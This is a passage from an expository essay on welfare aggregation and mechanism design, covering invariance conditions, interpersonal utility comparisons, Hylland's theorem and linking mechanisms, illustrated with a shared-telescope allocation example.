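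| Full comparability | The mean plus a function g of deviations from the mean, where doubling the deviations doubles g | Anonymity: g treats people alike. Anonymity, separability and strict Pareto, with three or more people: the sum, or strict priority for the worst off or the best off |
| Ratio scale with a common unit | Any increasing function whose ranking survives a common rescaling | Anonymity, separability, continuity and strict Pareto, with three or more people: a sum of equal powers of the utilities, or their product |

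Anonymity means that swapping people's utilities does not change society's ranking. Separability means that people who are indifferent between two outcomes do not affect how society ranks them. Strict Pareto adds that an outcome ranks higher if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The product of utilities also works when each person's utility has its own unit and a fixed zero, as in Baccelli's example.

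Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, recommend that engineers who share out water or road space use a table like this. The engineers would first decide which comparisons they can defend, then take a rule from the matching row. They could also start from a rule they want and find out what information they would need to collect to justify it.

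### Comparing gains

The proof that unit comparability and anonymity lead to the plain sum goes back to John Milnor, who used it in 1954 for decisions under uncertainty. The proof is short for two people, where welfarism lets us work with a ranking of utility pairs.

Under unit comparability and anonymity, (0, 0) ties with (d, −d), where A is better off by d and B is worse off by d. Suppose that (0, 0) ranks higher. By anonymity (d, −d) ties with (−d, d), so (0, 0) also ranks above (−d, d). Unit comparability lets us add d to A's numbers and subtract d from B's, because both zero points are arbitrary. This turns (0, 0) into (d, −d) and (−d, d) into (0, 0), so (d, −d) ranks above (0, 0), which contradicts the supposition. Supposing that (d, −d) ranks higher leads to a contradiction by the same steps.

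It follows that any two pairs with the same sum tie. For schedules P and Q, subtracting 9 from A's numbers and 13 from B's turns (12, 10) into (3, −3) and (9, 13) into (0, 0). If the sums differ, the pair with the higher sum wins. For example, (12, 12), with a sum of 24, beats (9, 13), with a sum of 22, because (9, 13) ties with (11, 11) and both people are better off at (12, 12) than at (11, 11).

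The proof never changes the unit, so even a principal who knew the exact size of every gain in some natural unit could use only the sum if the zero points were arbitrary.

Milnor's method for more people is to sort each list of utilities, subtract the smaller number in each position from both lists, and repeat. Take (5, 1, 3) and (2, 5, 2), which both add up to 9. Sorting gives (1, 3, 5) and (2, 2, 5), and subtracting leaves (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Sorting again gives (0, 0, 1) for both, so the lists tie. Anonymity allows the sorting, and we can subtract because the zero points are arbitrary.

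Without anonymity the result is a weighted sum. Suppose that at some point a gain of 2 to A makes up for a loss of 1 to B. Since the zero points are arbitrary, the same rate of exchange must hold from every other starting point, and since the common unit is arbitrary, it must hold for gains and losses of every other size. The assumption does not fix the rate itself, and Roberts notes that the weights are unrestricted, except that none may be negative and at least two must be positive to avoid a dictator. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, consider anonymity natural for agents of equal standing but possibly inappropriate when some have priority from the start. A research group that paid for half the telescope might claim such priority.

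Ranking gains and losses by size does not determine whether total utility rises. Suppose a change from y to x benefits person 1 and harms persons 2 and 3, and person 1's gain is larger than either loss. If the gain is 10 and the losses are 6 and 5, the total falls. If the losses are instead 3 and 2, the total rises, even though the order of the three sizes is the same.

Roberts explains how utility numbers fill this gap. Let z be an outcome where person 2 is better off than at y by exactly as much as person 3 loses. The two losses together then equal person 2's gain from x to z, so we only have to compare that gain with person 1's. Sen's version of independence allows this, even though it uses a third outcome, because comparisons with z have already helped to fix the numbers at x and y. Roberts thought this was not widely understood.

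Roberts also considered a society that may use only the order of people's gains and losses between x and y. The only rule left adds up the utilities of two people, with equal weights, and ignores everybody else. For a society of millions, that is hardly better than a dictator. When only two agents share a telescope, the restriction doesn't matter, because comparing the plain sums requires knowing only which of them has more at stake.

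### Comparing levels

Level comparability is easier to analyze if we convert an unequal pair of utilities, such as (1, 3), to an equal level. By the Pareto condition, society ranks (1, 3) below (4, 4) and above (0, 0). Somewhere in between is a level t, called the equal equivalent of (1, 3), such that society prefers both people having more than t to (1, 3), and prefers (1, 3) to both having less than t. A pair with a higher equal equivalent always ranks above a pair with a lower one.

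Suppose the equal equivalent of (1, 3) were 2. We can stretch everyone's scale so that 1 and 3 stay fixed and 2 moves to 2.5. Under level comparability this must not affect the ranking, so the equal equivalent of (1, 3) would have to be 2.5, which contradicts the assumption that it is 2. The same argument rules out every level strictly between 1 and 3, so the equal equivalent must be 1 or 3.

A common stretch can also turn (1, 3) into any other pair in which A is worse off, so the answer is the same for all of those pairs. The answer for pairs in which B is worse off is a separate choice. The two choices allow four rules, which judge a pair by the lower utility, the higher utility, A's utility, or B's utility, and the last two are dictatorships.

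With three people, the rule could also take the lower of A's utility and the higher of B's and C's. This rule depends partly on names and partly on ranks, as Roberts's general description allows. Gevers showed in 1979 that under anonymity the rule must follow the utility of a fixed rank, such as the worst-off or the median person. Maximin also requires that people with lower utility count for at least as much as people with higher utility.

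Maximin treats (1, 5) and (1, 9) as equally good, which violates strict Pareto. The leximin rule breaks the tie by comparing the next worst off, and so on up the ranks. D'Aspremont and Gevers derived it from level comparability, strict Pareto, anonymity and separability, plus an axiom needed only to exclude the opposite rule, which starts from the best off.

They also pointed out how extreme leximin is. Suppose one of a hundred agents has a utility of 1 and the others have 100 each. Leximin recommends raising that one agent to 1.01 even if all the others fall to 2. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe this as dictatorship by a rank rather than by a person.

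Leximin doesn't require a planner to know the sizes of gains, which might make it seem safer when information is scarce. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought that once people admit comparisons at all, this advantage is illusory and full comparability is the only natural assumption. They have a point, because it is hard to imagine learning that Ben is worse off than Ann without learning anything about whether he is slightly or vastly worse off.

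### Comparing both

Under full comparability, let w be the equal equivalent of (0, 1), which lies between 0 and 1 inclusive. Changing the common unit and zero can turn (0, 1) into any other pair in which A is worse off, and the equal equivalent changes in the same way. A pair with a lower utility of l and a gap of h therefore has an equal equivalent of l + wh. Anonymity makes w the same whichever person is worse off.

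The single number w describes every anonymous rule for two people, apart from how it breaks ties:

- w = ½ gives the sum, the only possibility under unit comparability
- w = 0 gives maximin and w = 1 gives the highest utility, the only possibilities under level comparability
- any other w from 0 to 1 requires full comparability

With w = ⅓, for example, the worse-off agent's utility counts twice as much as the other's. Schedule P is worth 10 + 2w and schedule Q is worth 9 + 4w, so P ranks higher whenever w is below ½. A principal who accepts full comparability and gives the worse-off agent's utility any more weight than the other's should therefore choose P.

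Roberts's formula for any number of people is W(u) = m + g(u₁ − m, …, uₙ − m), where m is the mean utility. The function g is homogeneous of degree one, so multiplying all the deviations from the mean by a positive number multiplies g by that number. It must also be chosen so that W rises when everybody becomes better off. For two people with the same w for both, g is −(½ − w) times the gap between them. Shilov and colleagues, who work with costs rather than utilities, suggest adding a fraction of the largest deviation to the average cost, as a compromise between efficiency and equity. The equivalent for utilities is to mix the mean with the lowest utility, and giving the lowest utility a share of ⅓ yields w = ⅓.

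Full comparability requires slightly more than comparing who is better off and how much each person gains. With w = ⅓, the pairs (80, 140) and (104, 98) are both worth 100. Adding 5 to all of B's numbers gives (80, 145) and (104, 103), and the second pair ranks higher. Subtracting 5 instead gives (80, 135) and (104, 93), and the first pair ranks higher. Neither change affects who is better off than whom or the size of anybody's gain, but both change the gap between A and B. A rule with w = ⅓ therefore needs statements that compare this gap with a gain, such as "A is further behind B than A would gain from this change".

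In their survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers also consider an assumption that allows comparisons of utility levels and of each person's gains, but not measurement of the gaps between people. Together with strict Pareto, anonymity and continuity, it implies ranking outcomes by the unweighted sum of utilities.

Separability, which requires that a choice not depend on the utility of people it doesn't affect, also excludes the intermediate rules when there are three or more people. Suppose a rule gives weights of 3, 2 and 1 to the worst-off, middle and best-off of three research groups. A and B would have (10, 30) under one schedule and (14, 23) under another, while C's utility is the same under both. If C has 0, the totals are 50 and 51. If C has 40, they are 130 and 128. The choice between the schedules therefore depends on C's utility, even though the choice doesn't affect C. Anyone who objects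 to this is left with the sum, leximin or its mirror image, by a theorem that Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978. But it isn't obvious that one should object, because C's utility affects whether A is the worst off, and a principal who cares about relative position may think that relevant.

### How far a concern for inequality can vary

Since w is a single number, society cannot care more about large inequalities than about small ones. Roberts illustrates this with a tie between (10, 10) and (8, 14). Halving everyone's distance from 10 turns (8, 14) into (9, 12), and doubling it turns (8, 14) into (6, 18). Full comparability permits both changes, so (10, 10) must also tie with (9, 12) and (6, 18). Someone might reasonably accept a gap of 3 for a slightly higher average but refuse a gap of 12. No rule that satisfies full comparability and the other conditions can express that view.

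The rule also can't depend on how well off everybody is. Adding 1,000 to all utilities changes no comparison of levels or gains, so the rule must apply the same trade-offs to two people in desperate poverty as to two people with more than they could ever use. This restriction doesn't affect utilitarians or followers of maximin, who would keep w fixed anyway. It troubles people whose concern for equality falls between the two.

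A ratio scale relaxes the restriction. Suppose utilities are positive and society adds their square roots. Then (1, 9) ties with (4, 4), because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2, which corresponds to w = ⅜. But (101, 109) ties with almost exactly (105, 105), so w is nearly ½, and the same gap matters much less when both people are well off. Doubling everybody's utility still has no effect on the ranking. For example, (2, 18) ties with (8, 8).

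Roberts gives an example of a rule that even a ratio scale does not support, W = m₁ + m₂ + m₁² + m₂². It ties (1, 5) with (3, 4), because 6 + 26 and 7 + 25 are both 32. Halving all the numbers gives 9.5 for the first pair and 9.75 for the second, so (3, 4) ranks higher. Multiplying them by 3/2 gives 67.5 and 66.75, so (1, 5) ranks higher. Roberts uses factors of 3/2 and 3, and (1, 5) ranks higher with both. Breaking the tie is enough to violate the condition that rescaling must not change the ranking, but the halving example shows that rescaling can also reverse it.

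To use such a rule, we would need a way to know how much well-being the number 1 stands for, which Roberts calls an independent yardstick. Roberts shows that money could serve as one if we accept the assumptions this requires about income and well-being.

The weaker the restriction on rules, the stronger the comparisons we have to believe in. Roberts remarks that "A is better off than B" is easy to understand, and "A is three times as well off as B" is much harder. With the telescope, never getting any observing time is an obvious candidate for zero, but it may not leave A and B equally badly off.

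For the ratio scale, Roberts assumed for simplicity that utilities are always positive, which Hammond points out violates unrestricted domain. Taking logarithms solves the problem, because multiplying every utility by b then adds ln b to every logarithm, and the weak welfarism theorem covers changes of that kind. This also works if all utilities are negative, but not if they can change sign.

### Do invariance conditions rule out too much?

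All these results depend on invariance conditions, which do not distinguish real changes in well-being from changes in the measurement scale. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) gives an example. On a common scale, two people have (40, 70) under x and (50, 50) under y. Society prefers the higher total if nobody is below 30, the line for being badly off, and otherwise gives priority to the worse-off person. It therefore chooses x. If everybody's well-being then falls by half, to (20, 35) and (25, 25), society chooses y.

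Finally, halving the unit of measurement doubles the numbers but leaves people's lives unchanged, so society should still choose y. But the numbers are (40, 70) and (50, 50) again, and independence requires society to choose x, as it did at the beginning. Morreau and Weymark see nothing wrong with society's choice changing when people become worse off. They think the problem is the framework, which cannot record whether the numbers changed because life got worse or because the scale changed.

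Sen had noticed the problem in 1977. He accepted that doubling all the numbers should make no difference if only the unit has changed, but called this requirement "quite a restriction" if everybody really is better off. He explained that the conditions cover both cases because personal welfare has no natural unit. This is a partial defence of invariance, since if nobody can say what a utility of 30 amounts to in a person's life, nobody can set a threshold there either.

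Morreau and Weymark's remedy is to attach a scale to each set of numbers. A rule to close a school in freezing weather works in either Celsius or Fahrenheit if the person applying it knows that 0°C is 32°F. In the same way, a danger line at 30 on the old scale of well-being becomes 60 on the new one. Society has a separate ranking of utility lists for each scale, and invariance only determines how to translate one ranking into another. The remedy requires a known scale, however. Morreau and Weymark compare utilities with grades, whose meaning an examiner can fix by describing what earns an A.

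Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, doubts that descriptions of this kind would work for well-being. A person's mass is not a number, although we use numbers of kilograms to represent it. Nebel treats well-being the same way, and ranks outcomes directly by people's degrees of well-being, without assigning numbers. This ranking doesn't depend on any choice of unit. An invariance condition here would restrict how society responds to real changes in people's lives, and the arbitrariness of units is no reason to impose that restriction.

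Nebel applies this even to the ratio scale with a common unit, which he regards as the strongest scale that well-being could plausibly have. If utilities can be negative as well as positive, invariance on this scale still excludes some reasonable ways of giving priority to the worse off. Suppose society adds up −e^(−u) for each person, so that a given gain counts for more the worse off the person is. Then (0.2, −0.1) ranks above (0, 0), with a total of about −1.92 against −2. Multiplying every utility by ten reverses the ranking, because (2, −1) totals about −2.85 while (0, 0) still totals −2. Invariance rules out this reversal, but someone who thinks that large losses matter disproportionately would want it if the tenfold increase is real.

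A defender of invariance could answer that well-being has no structure beyond ratios, so a small gain and a large one differ only in relation to other gains. Nebel does not think this settles the matter, because having a ratio scale for well-being does not entail that morality must ignore its absolute amounts. He grants the invariance conditions some force because they follow from a more general principle with some support in the metaphysics and epistemology of value. Other things being equal, he thinks a theory that satisfies this principle is preferable, but other considerations can outweigh it.

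Nebel also draws on the philosopher Isaac Levi, who warned in 1990 against assuming that every invariance condition expresses a belief about measurement. Someone might think that we can tell who is better off, but that this is morally irrelevant to how we should share things. That person would accept the invariance condition for unit comparability without believing that levels are incomparable. So Roberts's results show which rules fit which conditions, but a principal who adopts the sum has not thereby taken a position on whether we could ever know that A is better off than B.

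If Morreau, Weymark and Nebel are right, the fact that utility units are arbitrary cannot by itself justify ranking schedules the same way in Cases I and II of the telescope example. But the principal would still need evidence, beyond B's choices, that B has more at stake in Case II.

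## Why is efficiency clear among identical agents and unclear among different ones?

If all agents draw their values from the same distribution, then among rules that treat agents alike, one rule is best for every agent. The proof is a short argument about averages, and it fails when the distributions differ.

### Swapping the agents' names

In Case I of the telescope example, A and B each value a round at 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the four combinations of values are equally likely. If the higher value wins and A wins ties, A gets 3 in the two combinations where A's value is high and 1 when both values are low, so A's expected utility is (3 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.75. B wins only when B's value is high and A's is low, so B's expected utility is 3/4 = 0.75. If B wins ties instead, A expects 0.75 and B expects 1.75. If the principal tosses a coin before each round to decide who wins ties, each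 agent expects 1.25, which is half of the total of 2.5.

With more agents, the principal can draw at random which agent plays which role in the rule, so that each agent has the same chance of each role. Since all the agents have the same distribution, the value of a role doesn't depend on who fills it. Each of n agents therefore expects one nth of the total that the original rule produces. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, use this argument for votes on a proposal and add that an agent who does best by telling the truth under every version of the rule also does best by telling the truth without knowing which version applies.

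An allocation rule is anonymous if it depends on the reported values but not on who reported them. With identical distributions, any anonymous rule gives every agent the same expected utility, so the agents all rank anonymous rules the same way. A coin toss in every round yields (1, 1). Giving the item to the agent with the higher value, with a coin toss for ties, yields (1.25, 1.25). No anonymous rule does better, because expected total utility can't exceed the expected higher value, which is ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.5. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, conclude that ranking anonymous rules in a symmetric setting like this requires no interpersonal comparisons.

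In a vote between two alternatives, majority rule is best for everybody among the anonymous rules that reward honest voting, provided the voters' utilities are independent and neither alternative is favored in advance. But sometimes the people in a small minority tend to care much more than the people in the majority. Then a rule that tosses a coin unless the majority is large can make everybody better off, before they know which side they will be on. The averaging argument covers this case too, because it doesn't require independent values, only that swapping the agents' names leaves the joint probabilities unchanged.

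Much of the clarity about efficiency among identical agents comes from treating them equally. In Case I, giving A every round yields (2, 0), which is Pareto efficient because any other allocation would make A worse off. Letting A win all ties yields (1.75, 0.75), which is also efficient. Identical distributions therefore leave many efficient allocations, and one stands out only if the principal has already decided to treat A and B alike.

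The agents also agree only before they learn their values. An agent who knows that today's value is 1 wins with probability ¼ if the higher value wins and with probability ½ if the principal tosses a coin, so this agent prefers the coin. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when we judge people's welfare and in whether we account for incentives. If we judge welfare after each agent has learned its own value, and treat A with a high value and A with a low value as if they were two people, then every rule that always hands out the item is efficient, because nobody's chance of winning can rise unless somebody else's falls. The ex ante standard, which judges welfare before the agents learn their values, rules out more of them because it counts it as a gain to A when A gives up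 low-value rounds to win high-value ones.

### Many efficient allocations

In Case II, B's values are 10 and 30 instead of 1 and 3. If the principal maximizes the sum of the agents' values, B gets the item in every round, because B's low value exceeds A's high value. The expected utilities are (0, 20). The principal can instead apply the rule from Case I to each agent's own high and low values. The item then goes to the agent with a high value when the other has a low one, and a coin flip decides the other rounds. This gives expected utilities of (1.25, 12.5).

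Both allocations are Pareto efficient because each maximizes a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with positive welfare weights. A change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise that sum, so no such change is possible. The table uses weights of (1, 1) and (10, 1), with A's weight first.

| Who gets the item | Utilities (A, B) | Sum with weights (1, 1) | Sum with weights (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
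| A always | (2, 0) | 2 | 20 |
| High beats low, A wins ties | (1.75, 7.5) | 9.25 | 25 |
| High beats low, coin for ties | (1.25, 12.5) | 13.75 | 25 |
| High beats low, B wins ties | (0.75, 17.5) | 18.25 | 25 |
| B always | (0, 20) | 20 | 20 |
| Coin toss in every round | (1, 10) | 11 | 20 |

With weights of (1, 1), the principal does best by giving B every round. With weights of (10, 1), the rule from Case I does as well as any other. Pareto efficiency rules out tossing a coin in every round, since both agents prefer (1.25, 12.5) to (1, 10). But it doesn't rank (1.25, 12.5) against (0, 20), because in moving from the first to the second, A loses 1.25 of A's units and B gains 7.5 of B's.

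The first five rows of the table lie on the ex ante Pareto frontier, the curve of all efficient allocations when A's utility is plotted against B's. Lotteries between neighbouring rules give the rest of the curve. Starting from (2, 0), the first quarter of a unit that A gives up brings B 7.5, or 30 per unit. The next whole unit brings B 10, and the last three quarters bring 2.5, or only about 3.3 per unit. Every positive weight on A's utility relative to B's selects a corner or an edge of this curve.

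In Case I the frontier has the same shape with B's numbers divided by ten, and it is symmetric. If (a, b) is efficient, so is (b, a), and equal treatment leads to the midpoint. In Case III, where B's value is 1 with probability ¾ and 5 with probability ¼, the frontier is not symmetric. Its corners are (2, 0), (1.875, 0.625), (1.5, 1.25), (1.125, 1.625) and (0, 2). The mirror image of the second corner is (0.625, 1.875), but if A has 0.625, B can have at most about 1.79. Measuring B's utility in another unit would not make the frontier symmetric, because then even the two end points would not mirror each other.

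The averaging argument fails in Case III for the same reason. Take the rule that gives B the item when B reports a value of 5 and gives it to A otherwise, which yields utilities of (1.5, 1.25). With the names swapped, A gets the item only when A reports 5. A never has a value of 5, so B gets the item every round and the utilities are (0, 2). Choosing between the two rules by coin toss yields (0.75, 1.625), so the agents' utilities are unequal and the total falls from 2.75 to 2.375.

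Azrieli and colleagues give an example with three agents who vote on a reform. Agents 1 and 2 would each gain 10 or lose 100 from it, and agent 3 would gain or lose 1. Gains and losses are about equally likely, apart from a tiny chance that an agent has one of the other values. Among anonymous rules that only count votes, requiring unanimity gives the highest expected total utility, 21/8. An anonymous rule that also asks agents how much they gain or lose can raise this to 5. It passes the reform if everybody is in favour, or if two agents report 10 and one reports −1. It also passes the reform after a few odd combinations of reports, so that agents have an incentive to report truthfully.

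Under the new rule, agents 1 and 2 each expect 2.5 instead of 1.25, while agent 3 expects 0 instead of 0.125. Both rules ignore the agents' names, but the agents still disagree about which is better. The new rule gives a higher total if one unit of agent 3's utility is worth less than 20 units of the others'. Azrieli and colleagues assume that all units are worth the same.

### What makes two agents identical?

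If each person's unit of utility is arbitrary, it isn't obvious what it means for two agents to have the same distribution. B's choices fit the values in Case I and Case II equally well, so writing the same numbers for both agents sets B's unit equal to A's without any evidence from their choices.

One way to justify adding the numbers is to assume that equal numbers mean equal welfare. The sum then measures total welfare, and a utilitarian principal should maximise it. But maximising the sum gives no reason to prefer (1.25, 1.25) to (1.75, 0.75), because both add up to 2.5.

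The other way is to assume that agents who behave alike should get the item on the same terms. In Case I or II, this means that the rule for trading off A's high and low rounds against B's must be the same as the rule for trading off B's against A's. If A's expected utility under such a rule is u, then B's is cu, where c is the number of B's units that correspond to one of A's in the numbers the principal uses. The total, (1 + c)u, is highest when u is highest, so the value of c doesn't affect which of these rules is best. If the principal also considers rules that treat the agents differently, the best rule depends on c again.

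This second justification doesn't require anyone to believe that A and B have the same amount at stake. It would lead to the same allocation if B's research mattered ten times as much to B as A's does to A. Somebody who knew that it did might well object that B should get more than half of the contested rounds. So Schmitz and Tröger are right that ranking anonymous rules requires no interpersonal comparisons, but the decision to consider only anonymous rules already settles how the agents' claims compare. They call this restriction natural in a symmetric setting and add that a utilitarian would lose nothing by it. Most people would agree about two research groups with nothing to distinguish them, but the restriction is still an ethical judgement, like Robbins's assumption that people have equal capacities for satisfaction.

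### What a principal can achieve in a single round

So far the principal has known the agents' values. In practice only the agents know them, and in a single round the principal has no way to make them report truthfully. Suppose the higher reported value wins. If the other agent is honest, an agent with a value of 1 wins with probability ¼ by reporting 1 and ¾ by claiming 3. Both agents will therefore always claim 3, and every round will be a tie decided by a coin toss.

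No other rule avoids this problem. A's expected utility from a round is A's value times A's chance of winning, so whether the value is 1 or 3, A will make whichever report gives the highest chance. A will be honest only if every report gives the same chance, averaged over what B might report. If that chance is q, A's expected utility is 2q in Case I and B's is at most 2(1 − q). If both agents get the same utility, it is at most 1, so the gain from 1 to 1.25 is impossible.

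Aanund Hylland proved a much more general result in an unpublished paper of 1980. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a simpler proof. They consider rules that take everybody's cardinal utilities and return a lottery over three or more outcomes, where each person has a single favourite. The rule must satisfy two conditions:

- Strategy-proofness: nobody can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.
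- Unanimity: if everybody has the same favourite, it wins for certain.

The only rules that satisfy both are random dictatorships, in which each person has a fixed probability of deciding the outcome alone.

The proof begins with two people. Suppose A's favourite is x and B's is y, but B likes x almost as much. Under unanimity, B could get x for certain by claiming it as a favourite. To keep B honest, the rule must offer B something almost as good, so nearly all the probability must go to x and y. A would choose whichever report gives x the largest share of that probability, so the share can't depend on how A feels about the other outcomes. Further steps show that the same two shares apply to every pair of favourites, and then extend the result to more people.

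Random dictatorships can be very wasteful. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, 1,000 people each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. Everybody might be delighted with that compromise, but a random dictatorship never chooses it.

Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, apply Hylland's theorem to places in a motorway priority lane. Each driver has many favourite outcomes, since a driver who gets a place doesn't care who gets the others. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), Hylland and Shasikanta Nandeibam showed that with such ties the only reasonable strategy-proof rules are "weak" random dictatorships, in which, roughly, a second person chooses among the first one's favourites, and so on. Elokda and colleagues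 note that drawing drivers at random is such a rule. They add that Hylland also considered ex ante efficiency, which leaves only a dictator fixed in advance. In the telescope example, giving A every round is on the frontier, and tossing a coin for each round is not.

A principal could try to learn more by making people prove their need. In *Optimal allocation without transfer payments* (2010), Chakravarty and Kaplan considered signals that burden the sender and benefit nobody, such as a needlessly long application. They found conditions under which it is best to ignore such signals and give everyone equal shares or hold a lottery. In *Incentive Compatible Two-Tiered Resource Allocation Without Money* (2014), Cavallo considered a scarce good, such as time on a high-performance computer, alongside a plentiful one that everybody values about equally, such as time on an ordinary computer. Agents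 can show how much they want the scarce good by accepting a higher risk of getting neither. Even with identical distributions, this can beat random allocation only if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very high values are relatively common.

### Linking many rounds together

A repeated allocation offers more scope, because an agent can give up one round to get another. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, showed that the cost of keeping people honest becomes negligible if the principal links many independent copies of the same decision. In Case I with eight rounds, their mechanism works as follows:

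1. The principal chooses a target rule that is ex ante Pareto efficient, such as "high beats low, with a coin toss for ties".
2. The principal works out how often each agent should have each value. Here each agent must announce "high" in exactly four rounds and "low" in the other four.
3. The agents look at their values for all eight rounds and make their announcements.
4. The principal applies the target rule to each round as if the announcements were true.

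B announces "high" in half the rounds and "low" in the other half, and A doesn't know which are which. Announcing "high" instead of "low" therefore raises A's chance of winning a round from ¼ to ¾. If A moves a "high" to another round, the extra ½ chance moves too. That extra chance is worth 1.5 in a round that A values at 3 and 0.5 in a round that A values at 1, so A does best to announce "high" in the rounds where it is true.

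The general proof relies on the target being efficient. Suppose an agent could gain by shuffling its announcements between rounds. The other agents would face the same mix of announcements as before, so they would be no worse off. A rule with the shuffling built in would then be a Pareto improvement on the target, which is impossible if the target is efficient. No step requires comparing one agent's utility with another's.

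An agent sometimes has to lie. If A has a high value in five of the eight rounds, A must announce "low" in one of them. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced lies shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. With a fifty-fifty distribution, an agent has to lie on average in about 4 rounds out of 100, or about 40 out of 10,000.

An agent who is as honest as the budget permits gets close to its target utility whatever the others do, because they have budgets too. With three or more agents, the principal also has to check for collusion, and replaces suspiciously correlated announcements with random ones. The result also holds when the mechanism runs over time, if there are enough rounds and the agents are patient enough. An agent who has used up its "highs" then can't announce any more.

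The published paper contained an error in its definition of how truthful the agents would be. Jackson and two co-authors corrected it in a 2022 comment and showed that the theorem holds with a looser bound, under which the share of lies still approaches zero.

### What the principal has to supply

The principal needs to know each agent's distribution to set the budgets. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, calculated how much damage a mistake in the budgets does. In one of their examples, a doctor must prescribe each of three drugs a set number of times. With 200 patients and the right quota, at most 10 per cent of patients on average get the wrong drug. With very many patients and a quota that is one percentage point too low for one drug, fewer than 2 per cent do. The share of patients who get the wrong drug can be larger than the error in the quota because a doctor who runs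 out of the first drug may give some patients the second, which leaves too little of the second for others.

These guarantees are reassuring if the principal makes an honest mistake, but agents may want to mislead the principal. Suppose the principal applies "high beats low" in Case III, where B has a high value only a quarter of the time. With the right budgets, A and B expect (1.5, 1.125) per round. If B persuades the principal that its values are high half the time, B gets twice as many "highs" and uses the spare ones in low-value rounds. A and B then expect (1.25, 1.25), so B gains and A loses. Elokda and colleagues consider the assumption that the principal knows every agent's distribution particularly severe for large public systems such as roads and electricity grids.

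The principal must also supply the target rule. Jackson and Sonnenschein say that their mechanisms don't require interpersonal comparisons of utility, which is true of everything after step 1. The mechanism doesn't favour one efficient target over another. In Case II, any of the first five rows in the table of efficient allocations can be the target, and linking will get close to whichever one the principal chooses, such as (1.25, 12.5) or (1.75, 7.5). The agents' budgets are the same for both of these targets, with half the announcements high and half low.

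Linking can even implement some inefficient rules. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, given enough rounds, linking works for exactly those rules under which no agent would gain by shuffling its announcements among its different values. These include every ex ante efficient rule, but also a coin toss in every round, since announcements then make no difference. Linking fails for a rule that gives the item to the agent with the lower value, because agents would announce "low" when their values were high.

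In their first example, Jackson and Sonnenschein choose the target that maximises the sum of two voters' utilities. They describe the problem as "not an issue of inter-personal comparisons, but rather intra-personal comparisons". They are right in that example because the two voters have identical distributions, so the symmetry argument applies. If the distributions differed, the sum would be one of many possible targets.

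### Why agents would inflate their scale

The agents' own reports are a poor basis for setting the target, because an agent can gain by exaggerating its values. Suppose the principal asks each agent for its possible values and their probabilities, finds the rule that maximizes the sum of reported values, and uses linking to carry it out. If the agents are as in Case I and A reports honestly, B can report values of 10 and 30 and get every round. This raises B's expected utility, measured by its true values, from 1.25 to 2. A would then do well to report 100 and 300. If the principal allows no value above 1,000, both agents will scale up their reports until their high value is 1,000, and the principal will learn nothing about whose stakes are larger.

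Other mechanisms have the same problem if they reward a larger scale. Suppose B could have the values from either Case I or Case II, which rank all possible schedules in the same way. If a mechanism gives one version of B schedule X and the other schedule Y, and both versions prefer the same one of these, the version that doesn't get it can do so by behaving like the other. In equilibrium, then, both versions must find X and Y equally good, so a larger scale can't get B a schedule that B prefers. This holds whether the agents report numbers, bid with artificial credits or take turns.

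The argument would fail if agents could pay money, because an agent with ten times as much at stake would pay ten times as much, and the two versions of B would no longer make the same choices. Cavallo's plentiful good works in a similar way. It shows how much an agent wants the scarce good relative to the plentiful one, and Cavallo can compare the agents because he assumes that the plentiful good is worth the same to all of them.

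Elokda and colleagues conclude that any truthful mechanism without money should ignore the scale of people's urgency, but they want it to respond to the pattern of that urgency over time. If two drivers have the same average urgency and one is rarely in a hurry, they think that driver should have priority on the few days when they are. To combine the two aims, they recommend maximising Nash welfare, the product of people's gains over a benchmark. Like Baccelli's product of utilities, this criterion does not depend on the unit used to measure each person's utility.

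The incentive argument shows that there are limits to what the principal can learn by asking, but it doesn't show that the scale is morally irrelevant. A principal may have other evidence about what is at stake. If B's group tracks asteroids that might hit the Earth, the body that runs the telescope can give B's gains a larger weight without asking B how much it cares. It can then use linking to carry out the resulting rule. B has no reason to exaggerate, because its reports don't affect its weight.

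## Can a mechanism be judged agent by agent?

If the agents' reports can't show whose stakes are larger, a principal could stop adding utilities and instead compare what each agent gets with what that agent could reasonably expect. *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2019) takes this approach to allocating resources such as server time among a company's employees or food among food banks. It proves that an agent who bids with artificial credits can secure about half of a benchmark called its ideal utility, whatever the other agents do. Later papers raised that fraction and found other mechanisms with similar guarantees.

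### Ideal utility

Each agent has a fair share, the fraction of rounds to which it is entitled. The principal fixes the shares in advance, and they add up to 1. An agent's ideal utility is the most it could get per round if it had no competitors but could take the item in no more than its fair share of the rounds.

Let V be the agent's value in a round, α its fair share, and ρ(v) the probability that it takes the item when its value is v. Its ideal utility v* is the highest expected utility per round, E[V × ρ(V)], that it can get while taking the item in at most a fraction α of rounds, so that E[ρ(V)] ≤ α.

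The agent does best by taking its most valuable rounds until its share runs out. With a share of ½ in the telescope example, an agent in Case I takes the item whenever its value is 3, so its ideal utility v* is ½ × 3 = 1.5. In Case II, B takes the rounds worth 30, so its ideal utility is 15. In Case III, only a quarter of the rounds are worth 5 to B, so B fills the rest of its share with rounds worth 1 and gets ¼ × 5 + ¼ × 1 = 1.5.

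Multiplying all of B's values by ten also multiplies B's ideal utility and B's utility from any given set of rounds by ten, so their ratio stays the same. The table gives this ratio for two simple rules.

| | Ideal utility (A, B) | Coin toss in every round | Higher number wins, coin toss for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
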